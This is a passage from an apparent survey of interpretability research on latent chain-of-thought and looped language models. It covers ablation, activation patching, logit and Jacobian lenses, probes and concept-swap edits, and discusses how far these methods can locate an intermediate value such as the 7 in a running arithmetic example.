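Natural problems don't allow such exact predictions, so *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses a cruder intervention. It replaces one latent state with zeros, lets the model continue, and counts how often the answer changes. On GSM8k, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, depending on the slot. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the share was mostly below 10%. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's on the same base model, and answers changed less often with larger base models. In several cases, zeroing the middle slots changed the most answers.

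The same paper traces where the damage goes. It sets step t to zero, makes the model answer early at a later step s, and measures the shift in the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens:

W(t, s) = average of KL( P(answer at s) ‖ P(answer at s with step t at zero) )

A large W(1, 6), for example, means that the first step strongly affects what the model would answer at the sixth. In Coconut, the strongest links often ran directly from an early step to the last. CODI had fewer of these long links, and its pattern varied more across base models.

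*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports instead that the early vectors are "critical causal hubs". This agrees with Liang and Pan's swaps but is hard to reconcile with the peaks at middle slots. The disagreement could come from different models and tasks, or from the choice of zeros. Replacing a slot's vector with zeros removes everything it held, including signals that every problem shares, while a swap between matched problems changes only what differs between them. In Jin and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles, zeros changed far more answers than averages did, which is a reason to trust the swaps more.

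The same paper's corrective edits move the latent states towards the geometric and semantic patterns found in its analysis. If the edits improve accuracy as consistently across model sizes and tasks as the paper reports, the patterns are useful, but the improvement doesn't confirm the paper's interpretation of them. The edits could also help by pulling unusual states back towards the average. An equally large edit towards a pattern with no proposed meaning would test for this.

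### Slots against the prompt

In the experiments on single slots, the prompt still influences the answer and can counteract the patch. Aswal and colleagues measure both influences by inserting clean states at chosen positions into a run on a partner prompt with a different answer. They report a recovery score, which is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean output and 0 if it has no effect. To calculate the score, they average divergences over the answer tokens, skipping fixed phrases such as "The answer is:", which are the same in every run. The table gives scores for GPT-2 on arithmetic, calculated here from the average divergences they report.

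| Model | Clean prompt positions | Best single slot | All slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| CODI | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Pause tokens | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

In Coconut, clean slots with a corrupted prompt restore more of the original output than a clean prompt with corrupted slots. The slots can therefore affect the output more than the prompt does when the two conflict, provided that the patch covers all the slots. Aswal and colleagues describe CODI in the same way, but by these averages its prompt has the stronger effect. On Llama, the prompt has the stronger effect in every model, and patching all the slots scores only 0.20 for Coconut and 0.29 for CODI.

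Surprisingly, patching the pause-token model's slots recovers 0.43, almost as much as in CODI, even though nothing feeds back into them. This is because the patch includes whatever the slots have computed from the prompt. A high score therefore shows that the answer depends on the computation at those positions, whether or not the model feeds its states back.

On the ProsQA logic puzzles, clean prompt positions recover about 0.9 on GPT-2, and all six Coconut slots together only 0.07.

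### Finding the part of the vector that matters

Aswal and colleagues use gradients to find which part of a slot's vector, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, the answer depends on. For each slot, they calculate how a small change to the latent vector would affect the loss on each of many problems, and stack these gradients into a matrix. A singular value decomposition of the matrix finds the directions that the gradients share. They keep enough directions to cover 95% of the gradients' total energy, collect them in a matrix B, and rescale that part of the latent vector h:

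h ← h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

Setting α to 0 removes the vector's component along these directions, setting it to 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and larger values amplify that component. The control scales the components along an equal number of random directions in the same way. The table shows GPT-2's percentage accuracy on arithmetic when α is 0.

| Model | Directions removed, average per slot | Before | Sensitive directions removed | Random directions removed |
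|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 127 | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 122 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| CODI | 36 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Pause tokens | 142 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

For Coconut, removing about a sixth of the dimensions does nearly as much harm as removing the slots, which left 7.7%. Removing random directions does little harm, so removal alone doesn't explain the loss.

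The second row helps explain why this model's accuracy rose to 39.1% without its slots. Accuracy falls to 9.9% when the slots remain but their sensitive directions are removed, so the model evidently depends on its slots when it has them and switches to another method when it doesn't.

CODI loses only six points here, compared with 16 when its slots were removed. The information that matters in its slots may be spread over more directions than the method keeps. The method is also linear and works from small changes, so it can miss information that has a more complicated effect on the answer.

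The sensitive directions change from slot to slot. Aswal and colleagues measure how much these directions overlap between neighbouring slots, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). On arithmetic with GPT-2, the average overlap was 0.51 for Coconut and 0.27 for CODI, so an edit designed for slot 3 may miss the sensitive directions in slot 4. In CODI, the number of sensitive directions also alternates, with 51 at the opening marker, 14 at slot 1, 64 at slot 2 and 18 at slot 3. The larger numbers occur at the same positions where intermediate values are visible with the logit lens, which suggests that those positions serve a different function from the ones between them.

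The answer is sensitive to changes along these directions, but the method doesn't identify what each direction represents. An investigator who knows that 64 directions matter at slot 2 still doesn't know how to turn a 7 into an 8. The average vectors from donors with a known value are more useful for that. Transplanting only the part of a donor's vector that lies along the sensitive directions would combine the two methods and test whether those directions carry the value.

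### Vectors the model never produces

A patch can change an answer by giving the model a vector unlike any it normally computes, in which case the change is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily reasons. Aswal and colleagues, citing Grant and colleagues (2026), treat this as a known consequence of causal interventions. Their own amplification results show how it happens. The table gives the percentage of arithmetic answers that changed when they scaled up CODI's slots on GPT-2.

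| α | Sensitive directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17.7 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 58.2 |
| 25 | 39.2 | 90.8 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 94.4 |

Small changes along the sensitive directions alter more than twice as many answers as small changes along random ones. Beyond α = 5, the order reverses, and random directions change nearly every answer. Testing only α = 25 would have made the gradient method appear to pick the wrong directions. Small values of α are more informative because they keep the vector near those the model itself produces.

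The same trade-off appears when an investigator writes a concept into a slot without a donor run. One short project did this with the two-layer model that Hanlin Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained to find paths through a network. It added the embedding of a node that could not be reached from the starting point to the first latent state, at a chosen strength relative to the state's length. The later states then moved along links leading from the added node, as expected if the model searches from whatever the slot contains. At a strength of 1, the model's final state still favoured the correct target. At higher strengths it favoured the wrong target on average, and at still higher strengths the difference between the two targets shrank again.

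Results varied widely between networks, and the project compared the last latent state with the two targets' embeddings without checking which target the model would have output. The results are still some evidence that an extra candidate in a slot can influence the search, though the added candidate was much stronger than the weaker candidates the model itself puts there.

Real donor vectors are safer than scaled or invented ones, but a vector that is normal in its own run becomes unusual next to a prompt with different numbers. An average of many donors may not match any state the model reaches. The best available check is to patch in a donor with the same intermediate value. This creates the same kind of mismatch without changing the value, so any difference between its effect and that of a different-value donor is probably due to the value. In the team problem and its relatives, same-value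 averages did not change accuracy, so disturbance from patching is unlikely to explain the drop with the other donors.

### When the patch has no effect

Suppose we patch an 8 into Mia's third slot and the model still answers 12. The slot may be irrelevant, but the experiments above suggest three other explanations. Slots 1 and 2 may hold copies of the 7, as in Liang and Pan's two-hop model. The answer position may already hold a sum computed from the prompt. Or the slot's layers may have attended to the 3 and the 4 and undone the patch.

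Patching all the slots at once accounts for copies of the value in other slots, and patching every layer at the slot's position prevents the value from being rebuilt there. If the numbers in the prompt are a rival source of the value, averaging them out removes that source. In Coconut on GPT-2, recovery rose from 0.40 with the best single slot to 0.69 with all the slots, so an investigator who patched only single slots would have considerably underestimated the slots' effect.

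A negative result is also easier to believe if the same patch works somewhere else. Liang and Pan's 0% recovery for the last input is convincing because the patch recovered 100% at the answer position. This shows that the donor run contained the information and the procedure could transfer it, so the slots did not carry it. Without such a success, a failed patch might mean that the investigator chose the wrong layer, or an example in which both values lead to the same answer. Modulo 50, for instance, a last input of 10 turns intermediate values of 3 and 8 both into 31, so swapping them would not change the answer even in a model that relied on its slots.

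## Reading the state of a looped model

A looped model does its extra computation at the positions of ordinary text, over several iterations, rather than in separate slots. If each iteration performed one step of the reasoning, then on the problem about Mia's books the 7 would appear after one iteration and the 12 after the next, and an investigator could look up an intermediate value by its iteration number. Testing this requires a separate record of every iteration and a lens that works on all of them.

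### Unrolling the loop

An ordinary activation recorder keeps only the activations from the last iteration of a repeated layer, without warning. Wang and Reid avoid this by giving the software a longer list of virtual layers, each of which responds to only one run of a real layer. For Ouro, the virtual layer number is 48 × loop + layer, so the four loops end at virtual layers 47, 95, 143 and 191. For Huginn, layer i of the repeated block in iteration k is virtual layer 2 + 4k + i, with i and k counted from zero.

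Other mistakes are just as easy to miss. Huginn starts each run from random noise, so two recordings of the same prompt differ unless the investigator fixes the random seed. Its code can also switch off gradient tracking for every iteration, which makes all derivatives through the loop exactly zero. Wang and Reid guard against such errors by checking, among other things, that the last virtual state reproduces the model's own output.

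### One lens per iteration

Gurnee and colleagues built their Jacobian lens to map each layer's state to the model's last layer, but the target can be any later state. With v for the source layer and t for the target,

J = E[∂h_t / ∂h_v]

where E is an average over many passages of text.

When Wang and Reid used the last layer as the target in Ouro, the lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. This is partly because those loops are far from the target. A change made near the target has much the same effect on every prompt, but the effect of a change made tens of layers earlier depends on the prompt, and the differing effects largely cancel when averaged. This happens in ordinary transformers too, but there a few directions that encode nameable concepts survive the averaging. In Ouro, those directions are lost between one loop and the next.

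Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for the end of each Ouro loop. For Huginn, they fitted lenses for the ends of iterations 4, 8, 12 and 16, and later for the rest. Only the target changes between fits.

### Where the states are legible

The logit lens, which needs no fitting, shows how close each state is to a form the output layer can decode. The table compares the two looped models with an ordinary 64-layer Qwen model. It gives the share of positions where the lens's top token is the one the model goes on to write, and the average probability the lens assigns to that token.

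| State | Top token matches | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, inside a loop | 1–7% | – |
| Ouro, loop ends | 64–71% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Huginn, virtual layers 14 to 65 | 15–25% | 0.02–0.045 |
| Huginn, final state | 63% | 0.47 |
| Qwen, layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% | 0.003 at layer 36 |

Ouro's training made the states at its loop ends readable, but the effect is sharply localised. One layer before the end of the last loop, the top token agrees with the final prediction only 71% of the time. Agreement at the loop ends also varies, rising from about 60% after the first loop to 92% after the third. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) points out that the exit gate helps determine which states become readable, because it weights each loop's loss.

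Huginn's training applied no loss directly to intermediate states, yet these states are weakly decodable at every depth. Wang and Reid suggest this is because training stopped the loop after a random number of iterations, so the output layer had to work with states from many depths. Weak decodability at every depth is therefore poor evidence that a model's iterations were directly supervised.

The state at the end of a loop mostly shows what the model would write if it stopped there, which may not include the intermediate values it used. The Jacobian lens is more informative about those values. Wang and Reid asked the models to think of a sport and describe a big match without naming it. Inside Ouro's third loop, as the model began its description, the Jacobian lens gave "football" a probability of 0.50 and "rugby" 0.07, while the logit lens gave "football" 0.03. Ouro later settled on rugby,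 so the Jacobian lens's top word was only a candidate at that point.

The Jacobian lens is also limited, because it is built from a state's influence on the target and so assigns almost no weight to information the model is storing but not currently using. If Ouro stored Mia's 7 for later, the lens could miss it.

### The boot riddle in Ouro

Wang and Reid followed the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" through all four loops. The answer depends on Italy, which the prompt doesn't mention. In the middle layers of the first loop, the lens shows only surface associations, such as "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appears in the second loop and remains readable in the third and fourth.

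Predictions for other prompts settle at different times. For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" is Ouro's top prediction by the end of the first loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears at the end of the second loop, but the full answer doesn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth. Wang and Reid conclude that harder problems take more loops, and that the model has mostly converged by the third. They cite the exit gate in support, though it assigns nearly half its probability to stopping at the fourth.

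The word "Italy" is readable in both the second and third loops. Wang and Reid tested whether the model simply carries it across by mapping a state forward with the average Jacobian and checking whether "Italy" was still recoverable from the result. The similarity column compares whole states.

| Path | Layers apart | Similarity (cosine) | "Italy" arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to a later target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
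| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The path between loops preserves the overall state better than the path in Qwen does, but it loses the concept, so distance alone can't explain the failure. Wang and Reid attribute the failure to supervision at the end of the loop, which requires the second loop to convert its results into a form suited to predicting the next token. The third loop then converts that form back into its own internal one. This second conversion is nonlinear, so a single average matrix cannot reproduce it.

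*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for the conversion in a smaller Ouro model. Within each later loop, the logit lens's accuracy starts high, falls and then rises again, as expected if the early layers undo the format that the previous loop produced.

Wang and Reid go slightly beyond what the measurement supports when they describe the concept as destroyed at the boundary and derived again by the next loop. Ouro receives the prompt only once, before the first loop, so whatever the third loop uses to recover Italy must have crossed the boundary in some form, at some position. It may have crossed as the word "boot", or as an encoding of Italy that a linear map can't follow. Either way, an investigator can't use a linear map to trace a direction that represents Italy from one loop into the next, and has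 to find it again there.

### A moving window in Huginn

Lenses fail for a different reason on Huginn, which passes its state from one iteration to the next without decoding it. Each lens works only for the one or two iterations before its target iteration. On the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the lens for iteration 4 ranks "Tokyo" first at iterations 2 and 3, the lens for iteration 8 at iteration 7, and the lens for iteration 16 at iterations 14 and 15. An investigator with only the last lens would conclude that Huginn takes fourteen iterations to reach "Tokyo", although the word is readable by iteration 2. It stays readable mainly because the model receives the prompt again at every iteration.

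Uneven spacing between lenses can mislead in the same way. With four lenses, the number of readable concepts in one of Huginn's answers appeared to grow with depth, as if the model were accumulating them. With a lens at the end of every iteration, the growth disappeared, and the count stayed roughly level through the middle of the loop. The count had appeared to grow because later states were closer to a lens's target.

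An investigator can fit a lens for one of Huginn's iterations and reuse it for the others, as long as the lenses are aligned by distance from their targets. Wang and Reid independently fitted lenses for iterations 8 and 12 and found a cosine similarity of 0.9991 between them at the same distance. Shifting one lens by a single iteration reduced the similarity to 0.43. Ouro's loops match less well, averaging 0.885, although its last two loops reach 0.988.

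Shared weights are only part of the reason, since Ouro's loops share weights too. A layer's derivative also depends on the state it receives, so lenses should match best in a model like Huginn, whose state has nearly stopped changing.

### Cycles and repeated stages

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 iterations and measured how far each layer's state was from its final value. The states quickly stopped changing between iterations in Huginn, Parcae, and a Llama model converted to use a loop, but kept drifting in Ouro.

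A settled loop is still active. If S is the whole block and X a state that it leaves unchanged, then

S(X) = X

but the layers inside the block can each change X as long as their changes cancel by the end. Each layer settles at its own fixed point, and the state travels round the same closed path in every iteration. An investigator who compares consecutive layers will see the state moving constantly, while one who compares the same layer across iterations will see almost no movement.

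The computation along the path resembles that of a complete ordinary transformer. Ordinary transformers tend to mix information between positions in the early layers, form useful representations of the input in the middle layers, and refine the next-token prediction near the end. Ouro and Parcae repeat a similar sequence in every loop. The converted Llama repeats only the middle stages, and the layers outside its loop handle the first and last. Huginn's pattern of mixing doesn't match any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues examined, but its middle-stage representations improve for about ten iterations and then level off.

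These results count against a settled model performing a new reasoning step in every iteration, because a state that no longer changes can't be advancing through a problem. They don't rule out reasoning steps before the model settles. We would also expect a step-by-step procedure to repeat the same stages, because it applies the same operation to a different intermediate value each time.

### Two lenses that disagree

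Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such a procedure in Huginn. They gave it arithmetic problems with three single-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and made it answer directly. They then read its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the two layers that Huginn normally runs after the loop.

For one state at the end of the repeated block, the logit lens returned "unity" and "friendships", and the coda lens returned digits. The results reversed for a state after the first layer, where the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned words like "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues conclude that investigators have to check a lens separately for each layer of the block.

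To test whether Huginn works step by step, Lu and colleagues tracked the intermediate result 6 and the answer 7 in problems like 2 × 3 + 1. They used each lens at a layer where it gave sensible readings. Both numbers rose quickly in the rankings in the first few iterations, with the 7 generally ahead, whereas the 6 should have risen first if the model worked step by step. In most problems the two changed places at around the sixth iteration. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues leave that open.

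The test was hard for Huginn to pass. The model got only 19% of the full set right, and the analysis used the 67 correct problems in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, with no intermediate result to find. Lu and colleagues also say their tools could have missed a subtler or more distributed chain of reasoning.

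Wang and Reid's measurements don't entirely agree with those of Lu and colleagues. They found that the logit lens does best at the last layer of the repeated block, the same layer where Lu and colleagues got "friendships". One study used chat prompts and the other used bare arithmetic, and nobody has run both kinds of prompt through the same code.

### When the prediction stops changing

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the top prediction after every iteration in eight looped models to find when it stops changing. In six of them, including all four Ouro models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the model's answers were already final after the first iteration. Huginn was the only model whose predictions became final gradually, with 33% final after the first iteration and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations.

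Problem difficulty had almost no effect on how often the top token changed. Between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, the number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08. Huginn was again the exception, changing its prediction more often on arithmetic with longer numbers.

The apparent contradiction with Wang and Reid's finding that harder prompts take Ouro more loops may come from the choice of tokens. Wang and Reid chose prompts in which the next word depends on an unstated fact, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over every token in an answer, many of them routine. A harder problem may need a longer answer without making the typical token any harder. That average is little help in studying the few tokens on which a calculation depends, which are the ones an investigator would want to examine.

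### A task with known steps

On natural text, nobody knows what a looped model's correct state after three iterations would be. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains small looped models on a puzzle in which every step has one right answer. The prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. The model must output the node that many hops further on. A model that follows the ring must pass through each node in between, though it is never explicitly trained to represent them.

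Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's state after each layer to identify each node on the route. They counted a node as readable when a probe beat a control trained on shuffled labels by at least 50 percentage points. A linear probe can't follow a shuffled list of links by itself, so a readable node is good evidence that the model has computed that part of the route. The table shows the results for eight hops in three models that each apply 32 layers in total.

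| Layers in block | Iterations | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about one hop per iteration in two of three runs, ending by iteration 12 |
| 4 | 8 | roughly one hop per iteration, with a slow first hop and later two hops in one iteration |
| 8 | 4 | several hops per iteration, ending in the fourth |

The models thus fit the route into however many iterations they have. In all three, each of the eight hops takes very roughly three or four layer applications, counting the slow start. (This estimate is calculated from the table; Sesodia and colleagues do not report it.) The amount of computation a hop needs may therefore matter more than the boundaries between iterations.

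In an ordinary 32-layer model that learned the task, most of the route on four-hop problems became readable only from about layer 25 onwards, and then quickly. Looping seems to encourage gradual progress, but so does adding a training loss at intermediate layers, which produced a similar step-by-step pattern in the ordinary model.

The results here also depended on the choice of instrument. The logit lens revealed the route in only one training run for each number of iterations, and in the others it showed only the answer. In one run of the model with 16 iterations, even the probes failed to find hops two to seven, although the model answered 99% of the problems correctly. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found little in Huginn partly because they used no probes. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of iterations, which puts less pressure on a model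 to assign a fixed step to each.

Patching gave partial support for the staircase. Sesodia and colleagues copied the state at the answer from a donor input with the same ring but a different starting node. When they did this after the second iteration, two of three runs of the eight-iteration model always gave the donor's answer, so the later iterations depend on that state. A stricter test used a donor with a different ring. If the state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the ring in its own input. This happened above chance in only one of five runs, and there in at most 19% of answers. The state evidently carries more than the current node, or carries it in a form tied to the donor's ring.

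### Whether an iteration is a reasoning step

Probes are harder to trust on word problems. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made sets of ten questions that differed in a single digit and read Ouro-1.4B's state just before its answer. Comparing states within a set revealed the digit more than 90% of the time, so the state contained that information. A standard probe, which sees one question at a time, identified the digit only 15% to 23% of the time, against 10% by chance. If a standard probe usually misses a digit copied from the question, its failure to find a sum is weak evidence that the model never computed one. A probe's success is ambiguous too, because traces of irrelevant words and numbers reach the same position, and the probe may be combining inputs that the model has not combined.

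After controlling for this, Shalev Merin found a faint sign of an unwritten intermediate sum in Ouro. It accounted for under 1% of the variation that remained after removing the copied inputs, and could equally have been the answer combined with one of the question's numbers. In Mia's problem, a state that held the answer 12 and the final 5 would look much like one that held the 7. Whether Ouro uses the sum is unresolved.

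Accuracy by iteration doesn't suggest a long chain of steps either. When Ouro-1.4B answered GSM8K problems directly, its score rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four, but nearly all the gain came in the second loop. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Huginn's direct score rose only from 3.1% at 4 iterations to 4.9% at 32, then levelled off.

Probes can read some properties of a looped state without identifying any reasoning steps. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on looped states can predict, early in a written solution, whether the answer will be right, and that in Huginn this prediction becomes easier with more iterations. But a language model given the same text predicted correctness about as well across questions, so the text already contained much of the signal.

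One iteration can correspond to one reasoning step, as it roughly does in a small model trained on a single task with more than enough iterations. Looping alone doesn't guarantee this, and no experiment has shown it in Ouro or Huginn. An investigator knows from the iteration number when a state was computed, but still has to work out which iteration, if any, holds Mia's 7 for each model and probably for each kind of problem.

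## Changing the state of a looped model

Suppose the 7 in Mia's problem appears in Ouro's second loop, and an investigator overwrites it with an 8. Two more loops then apply the same layers to the resulting state. They may carry the 8 forward, producing 13, or add 3 and 4 again, producing 12. The investigator must therefore choose which iteration to edit and for how many iterations to maintain the edit.

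An experimenter can also choose whether to edit an activation or a weight. Overwriting an attention head's output in loop 2 leaves that head unchanged in the other three loops, while editing its weights changes it in all four. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates heads one application at a time, so a head that runs four times counts as four, and the percentages it reports are not shares of the model's weights. The choice matters most if a head does different things in different iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues point to evidence of this in looped vision models, where a weight edit would combine several changes.

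### Swapping a concept in Ouro

Wang and Reid edited single activations, using prompts whose answer depends on an intermediate concept. In a question about a capital city, for instance, swapping France for Japan should turn the answer from Paris into Tokyo. The Jacobian lens supplies a direction for each concept. If u is the concept's row in the output matrix and J_v the lens for virtual layer v, the direction is

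d = J_vᵀu / ‖J_vᵀu‖

The edit moves the part of the state that lies along the original concept's direction to the new concept's direction. Wang and Reid applied it at every token position, throughout the middle layers of the chosen loops, and checked whether the model gave the answer the new concept implies. The 192 trials were split equally among countries, months, animals and numbers. The last three columns of the table count redirected answers out of 48.

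| Ouro loops clamped | Answers redirected (%) | 95% interval | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38 | 31–45 | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 21 | 15–27 | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 only | 29 | 23–36 | – | – | – |
| 4 only | 25 | 19–31 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 7 | 4–11 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

With all three loops clamped, Ouro's redirection rate is close to that of the ordinary Qwen model, where the same kind of edit redirected 42% of answers. Ouro answered only 42 of 64 unedited prompts correctly, so some edits may have failed because it can't answer correctly about the new concept even without an edit.

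Nearly all the benefit of clamping three loops instead of one came from months and animals. For countries, clamping one loop worked almost as well, so Wang and Reid's conclusion that an edit has to span every remaining loop may be too broad. They suggest that swaps work better when the directions within a category are well separated. The average cosine similarity is 0.36 for countries and 0.67 for months, which fits that explanation. But animals benefited the most from the longer clamp even though they are nearly as well separated as countries, at 0.39, so something else must matter too.

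In the fourth category, numbers, swaps never redirected an answer under any condition in either Ouro or Huginn, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to change Mia's 7. Gurnee and colleagues had also found number words hard to swap in ordinary models.

Doubling the strength of the edit lowered its success rate to 7%, so a stronger edit did not make up for poor timing. However, Wang and Reid tested the doubled strength only with all three loops clamped, and a stronger edit in a single loop might have behaved differently.

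### Why single-loop edits fail

To find out what went wrong in the failed trials, Wang and Reid recorded the logit-lens ranks of the original and new answers at the end of each loop. Without an edit, the original answer has a median rank of 1 by the end of loop 2.

In the trials where clamping loop 2 alone failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4. The later loops rebuilt the original answer, which returned to first place.

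Later loops can't have caused the failures in loop 4 by rebuilding the original answer, because no loop comes after it. The edit in loop 4 failed because it came too late. The original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. After an edit in loop 3, one loop remains that can rebuild the original answer, but that answer is somewhat less settled than in loop 4. This may be why edits in loop 3 succeeded slightly more often, though the intervals for the three single loops overlap, so their order is uncertain. When clamping all three loops succeeded, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294.

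Wang and Reid write that the later loops derive the content again from the raw context, which for Ouro means whatever information about the prompt remains in the residual stream. The edit changes only a single direction in the middle layers, so the rest of the state probably still holds plenty of information about the original concept. This resembles information bypassing a continuous-thought slot, except that here the information that bypasses the edit is carried in the state under study.

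The same pattern appears in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the version that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Clamping loop 2, 3 or 4 alone redirected 17%, 28% and 26% of its answers, respectively, and clamping all three redirected 35%. So fine-tuning didn't remove the effect, but this isn't an independent replication because the model started from the same weights.

### Removing one direction or ten

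Ablation shows that an investigator can easily underestimate an early loop. Wang and Reid took 42 prompts that Ouro answered correctly, removed either one direction or ten from its state, and counted the answers that stayed correct.

| Removed from Ouro's state | Loops 2–4 | Loop 2 only | Loop 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of the prompt's key concept | 30 | 42 | 32 |
| Ten directions that best describe the state | 0 | 6 | 0 |
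| The direction of an unrelated word | 42 | – | – |
| Ten directions of random words | 37 | – | – |

Removing the concept's direction from loop 2 changed no answers, but this result alone doesn't show that the answers are independent of loop 2.

The wider ablation needs two runs. In the first, a search goes through the lens directions at each layer and position and picks ten that together reconstruct the state well. Collecting them as perpendicular unit vectors in a matrix Q, the second run replaces the state h with

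h ← h − QQᵀh

Removing ten directions in loop 2 alone left only 6 of the 42 answers intact. The later loops can evidently restore one missing direction from the rest of the state, but usually not all ten.

The control with random words shows that removing ten arbitrary directions isn't enough to cause this damage, but it doesn't match the size of the change. The search is designed to pick directions that account for a large part of the state, while random words probably account for little of it. Fifty directions chosen by the search explain 21.5% of the variance of Ouro's state but 4.3% of Qwen's, and Qwen kept 64% of its answers after ten were removed. The damage to Ouro may have been greater partly because more of its state was removed. A better control would remove an equally large component unrelated to the prompt.

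The ten directions may also include grammar, formatting or the answer itself. The wide ablation is therefore good evidence that loop 2 carries something the model needs to answer, but weaker evidence that it carries the intermediate concept. A narrow ablation targets the concept but leaves enough information behind for the model to recover it.

### Huginn's short memory

In Huginn, only edits near the end of the loop have much effect. Each lens works in a window of about two iterations. In a 16-iteration run, Wang and Reid clamped the concept in the last three windows, which redirected 25 of 192 answers (13%). Clamping only the last window redirected the same number, with the same counts in every category, while clamping only the second-to-last window redirected five. The rates are low partly because Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 unedited prompts correctly.

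The ablations are consistent with this. Removing the concept's direction left 17 of 28 answers correct, whether Wang and Reid removed it in all the windows or only the last. In the second-to-last window, removing one direction changed no answers and removing ten changed one answer. So, unlike in Ouro, a wider ablation reveals no dependence on the earlier window.

An early edit could fail because the lens direction that defines it stops being valid a couple of iterations later, or because the model overwrites its state. To find out how much Huginn retains, Wang and Reid intervened instead on the embedded prompt, which the model's block receives at every iteration. They took three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and, partway through a run, switched the input to the other prompt's embedding without editing the state.

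The output switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came as late as iteration 12. The old answer faded from the state within about two iterations, and the new one ranked close to first within about four. If Huginn had worked out its answer early and then simply stored it, the old answer should have remained after a late swap.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid scaled down the embedded prompt. At three-quarters strength, the model still gave the usual next token for at least seven of eight prompts. At a quarter or less, it did so for none, even when only the last four iterations received the scaled input. When they cut the input off at iteration 8, the median rank of the correct answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. On its own, this might only mean that the block breaks down on an input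 it wasn't trained on. The swap is more convincing because each replacement was an ordinary prompt embedding.

Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its state from the prompt and retains little from more than about two iterations back. An 8 written into its state at iteration 6 of Mia's problem would probably be gone by iteration 9, replaced by whatever the model computes from 3 and 4. If the investigator waits until the last few iterations to write the 8, the model has little time left to use it in the second addition. Swapping the embedded prompt redirects the model much more reliably, but it changes the question and can't isolate an intermediate value.

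### Edits that last

Some looped models do not undo an edit. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied two kinds of small three-layer looped model that follow a chain of relations through a network of entities. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain.

The first kind receives the embedded prompt at every iteration, as Huginn does, and keeps the current entity at the position where it will write its answer. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at that position with one from another problem, the model usually applied the next relation from its original problem to the entity from the other problem. An investigator who changes Mia's 7 to an 8 would want the same kind of result, with the model using the new value in its later steps. The ring models of Sesodia and colleagues mostly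 failed a similar test.

The second kind of model receives the prompt once and computes each entity at the position of the relation that leads to it. On chains of 14 relations, longer than any in training, changing the state at the fifth position made the model give the predicted wrong answer in 73.4% of 64 problems.

These models are poor at repairing damage. When Liang and colleagues replaced one early state in the second kind of model with its value from one iteration later, the entities further along stayed impaired after the intervention ended. The first kind of model showed no sustained recovery after making a mistake of its own. It received the embedded prompt again at every iteration, so having the prompt available isn't enough for a model to rebuild what it has lost.

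The difference from Ouro probably comes from how much one iteration can compute. In the chain task, each iteration advances the calculation by a step or two, so too few iterations remain to redo it from the beginning. Each of Ouro's loops runs 48 layers, and the answers in the concept swaps were usually settled by the end of loop 2. One more loop may be enough to repeat the whole calculation. If so, there should be more repair on easy questions than on those that need all four loops, which would be simple to check.

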